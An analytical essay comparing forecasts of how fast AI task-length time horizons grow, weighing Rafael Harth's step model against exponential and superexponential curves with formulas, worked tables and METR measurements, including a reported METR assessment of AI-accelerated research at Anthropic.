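Chess is another case in which steady gains require exponentially more effort. In *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, Harth discusses a graph comparing human players with chess engines. He took it to show that the thinking time a human needs to match an engine grows exponentially as the engine gets stronger. This was about what he expected. He wrote that a player can make up for a lack of skill with brute force, but that it "becomes exponentially costly". Another user replied that people would not beat the engines even by thinking for years. If so, even exponential growth is too optimistic an estimate. The example illustrates brute force well but is less relevant to training, which is a way for a chess engine or a language model to gain skill.

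Language-model benchmark scores often rise by about the same number of points each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. The LessWrong user shash42 calls these gains logarithmic but does not conclude that progress will be linear, arguing that scaling is still worth the money because of what it adds on long tasks. A few more points of accuracy on single steps can double the number of steps a model completes in a row, as Sinha and colleagues calculate, so a benchmark score can rise in a straight line while the number of steps grows exponentially.

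*A Bear Case* comes closer to Harth's position, suggesting that returns may end up linear while the cost of pretraining (training a model to predict large amounts of text) grows exponentially. This is a prediction, though, and the comparison of Llama and Qwen models in the previous section favoured a power law. None of these cases establishes that each further reasoning step costs a fixed multiple of the one before, as Harth's position requires.

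### What the commenters objected to

Harth qualified his argument by raising the possibility that sequential reasoning is a single trick, in which case AI might go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two more years. One commenter said that would have been their first thought. They saw no big difference between reasoning for three steps and for a thousand, apart from having to organise the work and check it along the way, and they didn't see why a model couldn't learn that too. Developers can compare many attempts at the same problem and train on the ways of breaking it up that more reliably lead to correct answers. The commenter added that humans must have got the ability from somewhere, and that the brain probably doesn't contain much specialised machinery for it.

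Harth replied that the disagreement probably depends on whether the brain has a lot of specialised machinery for assessing thoughts. He thinks it does, and said that otherwise he wouldn't consider assessment so difficult. He also distrusts the intuition that generation is the impressive part. People used to expect AI to be good at reasoning and bad at humour and creativity, but language models turned out to be nearly the opposite. Harth thinks people judge a mental process to be hard when they have no conscious access to it, whereas conscious processes may be harder to build. Another commenter agreed that the disagreement depends on this question, but argued that the human cortex is mostly uniform and that specialised machinery for assessment is minimal. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

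In the cost formula, a single trick would be anything that quickly brought $b$ close to 1, such as reliable checking of individual steps. Such checking doesn't require a separate module in the machine, so the objection could succeed even if Harth is right about the brain.

A different commenter questioned what Harth had inferred from DeepSeek's rechecking. The training of DeepSeek-R1 doesn't seem to reward shorter reasoning, so the model may recheck because nothing discourages it. Someone who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour would sensibly spend the other two checking the answers. Harth doesn't appear to have replied to this good objection. A long transcript on one puzzle doesn't show how much longer transcripts would get on harder ones.

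Even when rechecking is necessary, the amount need not grow exponentially with the length of the chain. If a model rereads all the earlier steps after every new one, a chain of $n$ steps needs about $n^2/2$ checks. If the number of checks it can run grows fivefold a year, the longest chain it can check grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year, doubling every ten months. Harth's conclusion requires the number of checks to multiply with each step, as it does when the model can only start over. Whether errors accumulate in that way has to be tested in experiments on long chains.

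Several people in the thread doubted that a known bottleneck could hold up the industry for a decade. If the missing assessor is what keeps today's models from general intelligence, AI companies will put their best researchers on it. They can raise tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and one commenter argued that with effort growing that fast, calendar time is the wrong measure. Another pointed out that researchers developed the transformer, the design behind current language models, almost as soon as there was enough computing power to make it useful.

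Harth answered by asking when to start counting. AI research began in 1956 and took 61 years to arrive at the transformer, so counting from the start of the field suggests that the equivalent idea for assessment should also take about 61 years. He didn't think this was correct, but he also rejected starting in 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled general intelligence. His answer shows how little anyone can infer from the history of one invention, but it doesn't explain why so much money would fail.

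Harth could have used the formula to give a better answer, though only a partial one. If $b$ stays fixed, raising the budget's growth from fivefold to 25-fold a year only doubles the pace, from 2.3 extra steps a year to 4.6. But the commenters expected the money to pay for new methods as well as more computing, and a better method could lower $b$. Money did go where they predicted. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably did not use a substantially better pretrained model, which would suggest that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that produces reasoning models.

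A commenter also objected that AI was progressing rapidly on exactly the kind of reasoning that Harth considered hard. AI systems were by then not much worse than the best eighth-graders at short competition mathematics with numerical answers, and they were showing some early ability to write proofs. Harth agreed that there had been substantial progress, but thought that school grades were the wrong scale. He wanted to know whether AI could match what a smart human does in five minutes, then in an hour, then in a day. This is close to the idea of a time horizon, so the two sides could have agreed on how to measure progress while expecting it to follow different curves.

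### Fifteen years

Harth guessed that artificial general intelligence was perhaps 15 years away even if everything went smoothly. He said in the thread that naively extrapolating the past year's progress gives roughly the same figure. He expected it to take that long because language models had only just started to reason in sequence, and he thinks general intelligence means outperforming what a smart human can figure out in ten years, which takes far more steps than what the same person can figure out in ten minutes.

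The estimate doesn't fit well with his step counts. Suppose the GPT-4 of April 2023 could manage one step, since it could at least guess, and the best models of early 2025 could manage four. AI would then have gained three steps in 22 months, and another 15 years at that rate would bring it to fewer than 30. That would be enough only if general intelligence needs a few dozen steps, or if each step comes to achieve much more, for instance because the systems learn to form the concepts of type C. Otherwise progress has to speed up considerably. A gain of ten steps a year would add 150 over the same period.

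Linear progress can also be fast. Harth said he was frightened by sequential reasoning that improved quickly but not exponentially, which he thought could still mean doom even if it took 15 years, a period he considers short. His disagreement with the commenter about the shape of the curve is therefore separate from whether there is anything to worry about soon.

He wrote the post when many people were shortening their timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Scepticism followed later in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Redwood Research's extrapolation from 2025 is fairly moderate by comparison. It assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete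 would double every 170 days, so that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years.

As an early test of his position, Harth thought two to three years might be enough to mostly confirm or falsify the single-trick view, which means sometime between February 2027 and February 2028. A partial test came in 2025, when developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research, this brought no very large jump. That is evidence against a trick that takes AI from 4 steps to 1,000 almost at once, but not against a fixed doubling time, which also predicts no such jump.

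Harth did not accept METR's measurements as a test when they appeared. He called METR "a flawed measure" and predicted that a paper, evidently METR's, was "not going to age well". He objected to the choice of tasks. He wrote that one can find sets of tasks on which the points fit an exponential curve, but he did not believe that AI could do an hour's worth of thinking on most questions of practical relevance. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Unlike Harth, that author still believes in the core results.

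If measured time horizons can't change Harth's mind, a model that correctly rejects the prevailing view on some question might. He said he would be "properly terrified" by one that could tell him outright that such a view was dumb. Nobody can score this objectively, and he suspects the same is true of every milestone that matters. He may be right, but that leaves him as the judge of his own forecast. He has admitted that he wants language models to be a smaller deal than they are, and he worries a lot that this clouds his judgment. He was also interested in a bet much larger than the $100 another user had put up, but was still looking for a good criterion to settle it. Harth's LessWrong profile shows no revised date for general intelligence, although it lists only his top posts and he could have given one in a comment.

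## The case that the doubling time itself changes

Some forecasters agree with Harth that no fixed doubling time is plausible but reject the step model. Most of them expect doublings to come faster and faster, either because long tasks have a lot in common with even longer ones or because AI speeds up AI research. Others expect doublings to slow down as developers run out of ways to multiply computing power.

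### Why long tasks might be easier to double

Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. The second year brings more planning and more mistakes to catch, but the first year already required both. Going from a one-day task to a two-day task may require more new abilities. If so, AI systems need fewer new abilities for each further doubling of task length, and if they learn at a steady rate, the doublings come closer together.

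AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, makes this argument in detail in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The response compares the doubling of task length from one minute to two with the doubling from 1,000 years to 2,000. Success on a one-minute task depends mainly on specialised knowledge. A very long task is more like a loop in which the worker divides up the task, attempts a part, moves on if it works, and otherwise tries again or changes the plan. Every pass uses the same few skills, so an AI system that improves at them improves at many long tasks at once.

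One of these skills is noticing and correcting mistakes, which could produce superexponential growth in the simple model of steps. Suppose a system gets 2% of its steps wrong, and the share of those mistakes that it repairs rises from 50% to 90% by ten percentage points a year. The longest chain it completes half the time then grows from about 69 steps to 87, 116, 173 and 347, an increase of a quarter in the first year and a doubling in the fourth. One more year at that pace would leave no unrepaired mistakes, and so no limit on length, but that last year is doubtful. If the unrepaired share halved every year instead, it would never reach zero, and growth would be exponential.

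Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of task difficulty partly test whether longer tasks have more in common. If so, each doubling of human time should add less difficulty among the longest tasks. They instead found that difficulty flattens out towards the short end. But their tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks of weeks to months.

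The comparison with people may also be misleading. Employers fill long-term jobs after a week's trial, which works because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. A sceptic on LessWrong objects that AI systems can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs, so an AI's success on short tasks is weaker evidence that it will succeed on long ones. The sceptic still finds it plausible that an AI able to do weeks of real work would need only slight changes to do years of it, but thinks real work is harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. The horizon measured on benchmarks might therefore be several months by the time an AI can do weeks of real work.

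### How a series of doublings reaches infinity

The *AI 2027* authors turned the idea into a simple model, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last. Strictly, it takes less effective compute, but the two are equivalent if effective compute grows exponentially. Let the first doubling take a time $t_1$ and each later one $d$ times as long as the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is then

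$$T_n = t_1\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}) = t_1\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

The second form comes from multiplying the sum in brackets by $d$, which moves every term one place along, and subtracting the result from the original sum. This leaves only $1 - d^n$. When $d$ is below 1, $d^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the total time never exceeds $t_1/(1-d)$, however many doublings it includes. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite time, and the horizon is infinite at the end of it.

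If the first doubling takes five months and $d = 0.9$, the limit is 50 months. The table starts from a one-hour horizon and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each takes 5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half a working year | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | About 500 working years | 100 | 44 |
| 40 | About 550 million working years | 200 | 49 |
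| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 50 |

In the model, the fortieth doubling takes about two and a half days. Readers need not take that literally, because an AI with a time horizon of centuries can already do almost any project that people undertake. The first ten or fifteen doublings are the ones that matter in practice.

Growth is exponential at $d = 1$. When $d$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At $d = 2$ it takes twice as long, so growth is linear. This is the simplest step model, in which human time is proportional to steps.

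Small differences in $d$ greatly change the date when the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes five months, this happens after 50 months at $d = 0.9$, about 63 at 0.92 and 100 at 0.95. The *AI 2027* model used 0.9 in its superexponential case, which it weighted at 45%. Lifland later estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, before checking what his answers implied for $d$. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He and his colleagues chose a median of 0.92 for their next model. His estimates come from one person's experience of coding projects, and he says they are not very strong evidence.

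### What titotal objected to

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal thought the model gave superexponential growth more weight than the arguments for it justified, and that the recent speed-up in the data was probably either a blip or a switch to a faster exponential. titotal also drew several quite different curves through the same past data.

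The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up is weak evidence. It also admitted that its reasoning was underdeveloped when it published the model. But it concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, because it relies on the conceptual arguments rather than the shape of the data. This position is consistent, but it means the measurements available in 2025 could hardly have counted against the model.

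Another objection was that the formula $t_1/(1-d)$ doesn't include the present time horizon. With the same $t_1$ and $d$, the model predicts an infinite horizon on the same date whether AI systems can now do 15 minutes of work or 15 nanoseconds. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because they think the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems are. If the true horizon is an eighth of the measured one, AI is three doublings further back on the curve, so the next doubling takes $5/0.9^3$ or about 6.9 months instead of five, and the infinite horizon arrives after 69 months instead of 50.

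The reply works, but it makes the model depend on measuring the present horizon correctly. It also implies that past doublings were slower. With the same numbers, the doubling ten places back would have taken 14 months. titotal had run the model backwards and found that its superexponential version matched the measured history poorly. The authors traced this largely to a bug in their code. They say the superexponential version fits much better with the bug fixed, but they admit that this was luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing.

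Fixing the bug alone delayed the forecast's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the authors' own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

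### Must the horizon become infinite?

The authors' other conceptual argument concerns an AI that can do everything human experts can do. Kwa and colleagues had pointed out in their original paper that an AI able to do this at a given success rate has an infinite time horizon at that rate. Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, and people have done all the tasks in question, so none is too long for such an AI. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

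This argument depends on measuring the horizon in human time. The AI Futures Project accepts that some problems may always be too hard for any AI, and that a horizon measured in steps might stay finite. But if even the best people can't reliably chain more than some number of steps, an AI that passes that number has an infinite horizon in human time, even if it gained one step at a time. The step model could therefore also end in superexponential growth of the horizon measured in hours.

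An AI could also be better than people at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon, if its success rate fell below the threshold on extremely long tasks. The authors think this is less likely. They imagine human coders sped up a hundredfold, who could make a hundred independent attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has at least a 2% chance of working and the coders can tell when one has worked, they succeed more than 80% of the time. The argument therefore depends on reliable checking, which Harth thinks language models can't do.

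The sceptic on LessWrong thinks the argument assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence is impossible without superexponential growth, that may only mean that AI isn't on course for superintelligence. A superintelligence might also have a horizon of thousands or millions of years, which exponential growth would reach in time. And even if the curve eventually becomes vertical, the argument doesn't show when growth will stop being exponential. The authors concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they don't expect it to.

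### When AI speeds up AI research

Doublings could also come faster without getting any easier, if AI does more of the research that leads to them. If each doubling of the horizon makes research 10% faster and the first doubling takes a time $D$, the next takes $D/1.1$ and the one after that $D/1.21$. This is the *AI 2027* series again, with $d$ at about 0.91. The horizon would reach infinity after $11D$, or just under six and a half years if $D$ is seven months.

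The result depends on how the speed-up accumulates. If each doubling adds 10% of the original speed, so that research runs at 1.1, 1.2 and then 1.3 times its first pace, the doubling times are $D$, $D/1.1$, $D/1.2$, $D/1.3$ and so on. Their sum has no limit, so the horizon still grows superexponentially but doesn't become infinite on any date. Research may also get harder. If each doubling takes 10% more research than the last, a 10% gain in speed only keeps the doubling time constant.

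AI doesn't have to do research alone for this feedback to start. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A chart of time horizons can't show whether faster doublings come from this feedback or from easier tasks, because both can produce the same curve, but records from inside an AI company might.

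### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff examined such records at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to Zvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes much of the report, they had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code. They also held about 15 interviews.

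The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

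The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's figure, in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and that its rate otherwise didn't change.

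The AI Futures Project treats steady growth in the Epoch version of the index as analogous to exponential growth in time horizons. If the analogy also holds for Anthropic's version, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would cut a seven-month doubling time to less than four months. But comparing the rates before and after can't show that the doubling time is still shrinking, because a single switch to a faster fixed rate would give the same result, which is what titotal suspected happened in the earlier speed-up.

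METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the use of AI alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the old rate.

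The evidence for how much AI contributed to the speed-up is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up itself. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains. Staff also said that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

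Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a note by the lead author of METR's original paper, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. Even if researchers' output did double, the pace of progress would not necessarily double, because experiments also need compute.

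Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR did publish its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

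METR gives reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. But further automation could speed up research more than the estimate allows for.

Whether the doubling time keeps shrinking depends largely on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident, because its view changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

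### The forecasts of November 2026

Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines an automated coder as AI that is good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The group's new forecasts, quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, go much further. All its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher, one that can take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group says METR's report was the biggest single influence on the change and that, if METR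 is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Much of a three-year shift therefore depends on an assessment of one company, and nobody outside it can inspect the best evidence. The shift may still be justified, because in a model with feedback a small change in the assumed acceleration can move the date by years, but the forecast could move back just as easily. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, although he thinks many people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier.

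### Why the doubling time might lengthen

The recent speed-up may include a gain that developers can make only once. Reinforcement learning at first used a small share of their compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute by diverting compute from other uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total compute grows fourfold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 64% in two years. Reinforcement learning compute then grows 32-fold a year. If the time horizon is a power of that compute, it grows 2.5 times as fast as it would with a constant share, because 32 is 4 to the power of 2.5. A doubling time of ten months would fall to four. But the share can't exceed 100%, and once it stops rising, the doubling time returns to ten months.

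The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a slowdown of this kind. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will take up a sizeable share of compute spending. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which fits this explanation. METR's results fit the prediction less well, because progress at Anthropic was still unusually fast in October 2026, but the prediction also allows for a slowdown in 2027.

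Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Claude Mythos's jump in performance may reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. METR later found that training compute didn't grow faster, which counts against this explanation.

Slower growth in total compute would have a longer-lasting effect. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the doubling time. If compute grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months. A one-hour horizon would then grow to about 35 hours in six years, instead of about 1,250.

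If compute growth kept slowing, each doubling would take longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* formula, this means a $d$ above 1. With a first doubling of five months and $d = 1.1$, ten doublings take 80 months instead of 50, and twenty take almost 24 years instead of a little over eight. The sum of the doubling times has no limit, and the horizon grows polynomially. The AI Futures Project gave this kind of growth a 10% chance in its original model.

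A lack of money was not yet causing such a slowdown in 2026. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he had data for. Revenue can't keep growing that fast for many years, but Whitfill and colleagues' model, which ties algorithmic progress to compute for experiments, may exaggerate the effect when it slows. If AI researchers can get more out of each experiment, slower growth in compute would lengthen the doubling time by less than the model predicts. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, but METR's published findings don't show whether compute for experiments grew faster.

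## What each view predicts for the length of tasks

Harth's claim is about steps, so it gives no curve in hours until someone says how long people need for a chain of $n$ steps. He said only that he thinks humans need more than twice the time for twice the steps. The simplest formula with this property makes human time a fixed power of the number of steps:

$$T(n) = c\,n^{k}, \qquad k > 1$$

Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the time people take by $2^k$, whatever the length of the chain. At $k = 2$, the time quadruples. In the earlier example, where doubling the steps tripled the time, $k$ is about 1.6.

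### How much longer people need for twice the steps

A hypothetical task shows what could raise or lower $k$. Suppose someone needs 10 minutes to read the instructions, five minutes for each step, and one minute to recheck each earlier step before starting the next. Two steps take 21 minutes and four take 36, which is less than twice as long because the reading happens only once. Eight steps take 2.2 times as long as four, and 80 take 3.6 times as long as 40. So $k$ starts below 1 and rises towards 2 as rechecking takes up more of the time.

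The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where planners have long estimated the effort a program needs as a power of the amount of code. Barry Boehm published the best-known formula, the Constructive Cost Model or COCOMO, in 1981 after studying 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. Its exponents run from 1.05 for small teams on familiar problems to 1.20 for software that must work under tight constraints. Walston and Felix found an exponent of only 0.91 in data from IBM, according to *COCOMO*, a short guide to the model. Boehm later led work on a successor, described in the University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*. *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (2016) calculates that the successor's most extreme settings allow exponents from 0.97 to 1.71.

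These figures suggest a $k$ only slightly above 1, but they are a rough guide. A line of code is not a step, many lines don't depend on one another, and some of the extra effort on a large project goes into coordinating people.

Harth's own step counts point to a higher value of $k$. METR's January 2026 table gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from early 2023, and 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If, as before, the first GPT-4 could manage one step and the best models of early 2025 could manage four, then the number of steps grew 4-fold while the human time grew 17-fold, which makes $k$ about 2. Since Harth made up the figure of four steps, this only shows that $k = 2$ is consistent with his view.

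In the earlier example of the row of switches, human time doubled with each step, so the step model also gave a fixed doubling time. If each step instead multiplies human time by $b$, the doubling time is $N \ln 2/\ln b$ months.

METR's results are compatible with AI adding one reliable step at a time if each step is a fixed amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that ability rose steadily and that each doubling of the time a task takes people added nearly the same difficulty. Systems would then gain steps at a steady rate while the time people need grew exponentially with the number of steps, and both claims of February 2025 would be right.

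But Harth's steps are inferences, and they may not all add the same amount of difficulty. If they did, and $k$ were 2, doubling task length from 8 hours to 16 would add four times as much difficulty as doubling it from 30 minutes to an hour. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight over that range, so at least one of those two assumptions is wrong for METR's tasks.

### The growth curve of the step model

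A system that starts at $n_0$ steps and gains one every $N$ months can chain $n_0 + t/N$ steps after $t$ months. Putting this into the formula for human time, and writing $h_0$ for the horizon at the start, gives

$$h(t) = h_0\left(\frac{n_0 + t/N}{n_0}\right)^{k} = h_0\left(1 + \frac{t}{n_0 N}\right)^{k}$$

This is polynomial growth. The horizon has doubled when the number of steps has grown by a factor of $2^{1/k}$, so the doubling time, counted from month $t$, is

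$$D(t) = \left(2^{1/k} - 1\right)\left(n_0 N + t\right)$$

The doubling time increases steadily with $t$. At $k = 2$ the first bracket is 0.41, so each month adds about twelve and a half days to the doubling time.

Each doubling also takes $2^{1/k}$ times as long as the one before. This ratio is the $d$ of the *AI 2027* formula, so a single number can describe all three views. The earlier example of slowing compute had $d = 1.1$, which gives the same curve as a step model with $k \approx 7.3$. So doubling times that keep getting longer would not by themselves show that Harth is right about the cause.

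### A worked comparison

Suppose that the best AI system in mid-February 2025 has a time horizon of one hour and can chain four steps, and that $k = 2$. Suppose the step model and the exponential both reach 16 hours after 14 months. In the step model, a 16-fold rise in human time requires four times as many steps, so the system must gain 12 steps in 14 months, or one every 1.17 months. In the exponential, the horizon must double four times, or once every 3.5 months. That doubling time is plausible because METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

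| Months | Date | Steps | Step model (hours) | Exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | September 2025 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | April 2026 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 21 | November 2026 | 22 | 30 | 64 |
| 28 | June 2027 | 28 | 49 | 256 |
| 42 | August 2028 | 40 | 100 | 4,096 |

The step model predicts longer tasks than the exponential for the first 14 months. Its first doubling takes less than two months, but a doubling takes almost eight months by April 2026 and more than 19 by August 2028. The exponential reaches tasks of 167 hours, or one working month, in April 2027, and the step model reaches them in October 2029. For August 2028, the step model predicts tasks of two and a half working weeks, while the exponential predicts tasks of about two working years.

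The two curves would be identical if each further step added 26% to the time people need. With $k = 2$, the percentage added falls from 56% at the fifth step to 13% at the seventeenth and 5% at the forty-first.

Harth's guess that the system started at four steps doesn't affect the curve in hours once the curve's two fixed points are given. If the system had started at eight steps, it would have needed 24 more in the same 14 months, or one every 0.58 months, and its horizon would have been the same on every date. The starting number matters only if someone knows $N$ independently. At one step every 1.17 months, a system that started at eight steps would reach about 6 hours after 14 months instead of 16.

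The value of $k$ matters much more. All the curves in the next table pass through one hour in February 2025 and 16 hours in April 2026. In the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes about four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it.

| Curve | Time of each doubling relative to the last | 7 months | 21 months | 28 months | 42 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
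| Step model, $k = 1$ | 2 | 8.5 hours | 24 hours | 31 hours | 46 hours |
| Step model, $k = 1.2$ | 1.78 | 7.8 hours | 25 hours | 35 hours | 55 hours |
| Step model, $k = 2$ | 1.41 | 6.3 hours | 30 hours | 49 hours | 100 hours |
| Step model, $k = 4$ | 1.19 | 5.1 hours | 39 hours | 81 hours | 256 hours |
| Exponential | 1 | 4 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |
| Superexponential | 0.9 | 3.5 hours | 118 hours | about 2,100 hours | Infinite |

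With the exponents typical of software projects, the step model's curve is close to a straight line. The curve approaches the exponential slowly as $k$ rises. Even at $k = 4$, where twice as many steps take people 16 times as long, the model predicts a sixteenth of the exponential's horizon after 42 months. The superexponential curve becomes infinite after just under 41 months, in July 2028. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, it would become infinite in about June 2031.

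### How the curves compare with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Three leading systems released in 2025 allow a first check: OpenAI's o3 (April) and GPT-5 (August), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November). The table gives, in minutes, METR's January 2026 values with their 95% confidence intervals, followed by the illustrative curves' predictions for the release dates.

| System | METR's value (interval) | Step model, $k = 1$ | Step model, $k = 2$ | Exponential | Superexponential |
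|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 (74–201) | 191 | 124 | 90 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 214 (117–480) | 430 | 299 | 187 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (170–729) | 660 | 540 | 381 | 333 |

Every curve, including the straight line, falls inside every interval. The exponential is closer than the step model with $k = 2$ to the values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the step model is closer for o3. METR's later correction changes little. In March 2026, METR explained that its original fit had inflated the horizons of strong systems in particular. If the correction lowered the upper end of each interval by the full 20%, the straight line would fall outside all three, but the curve with $k = 2$ would stay inside.

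The intervals may overstate the uncertainty about the trend's shape. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one value because errors are highly correlated between systems: a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every system's horizon. METR's note on the limits of time horizons puts the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less for comparisons between systems.

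Even the comparisons depend on the tasks, though. METR's new values imply a doubling time of 4.5 months from o3 to GPT-5 and 6.2 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. The step model predicts this kind of slowdown. On METR's previous suite, however, the same three systems had horizons of 94, 138 and 289 minutes, which imply doubling times of 6.7 and then 3.4 months. That speedup would fit the superexponential view. Three systems are not enough to show that the doubling time is changing when a new set of tasks can reverse the direction of the change.

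Forecasts from February 2025 are easier to test because the forecasters didn't know where the curves would end up. The commenter assumed a starting task length of one hour for software and expected it to double about every four months. This predicts 163 minutes for GPT-5 and 302 for Claude Opus 4.5, close to METR's estimates of 214 and 320. The more cautious doubling time of six months predicts 117 and 176, at the bottom of METR's intervals for the two models.

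Harth didn't specify $N$, so he made no numerical forecast, but his count of three steps in 22 months suggests a rate of one every 7.3 months. With $k = 2$ and the same one-hour start, this rate predicts 86 minutes for GPT-5 and 104 for Claude Opus 4.5, both below METR's intervals. Matching METR's values would take a new step every 1.6 to 1.8 months, about four times the earlier pace. The step model fits these results only if steps came much faster in 2025 than Harth's counts for the two previous years imply.

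### Older systems

Data over a longer period distinguish some of the curves better. Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line fits the horizons from 2019 to 2025 poorly and an exponential fits them very well, which counts against a step model with $k = 1$ over the whole period. As *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes, the only other curve Kwa and colleagues tested was hyperbolic, so they did not test higher values of $k$.

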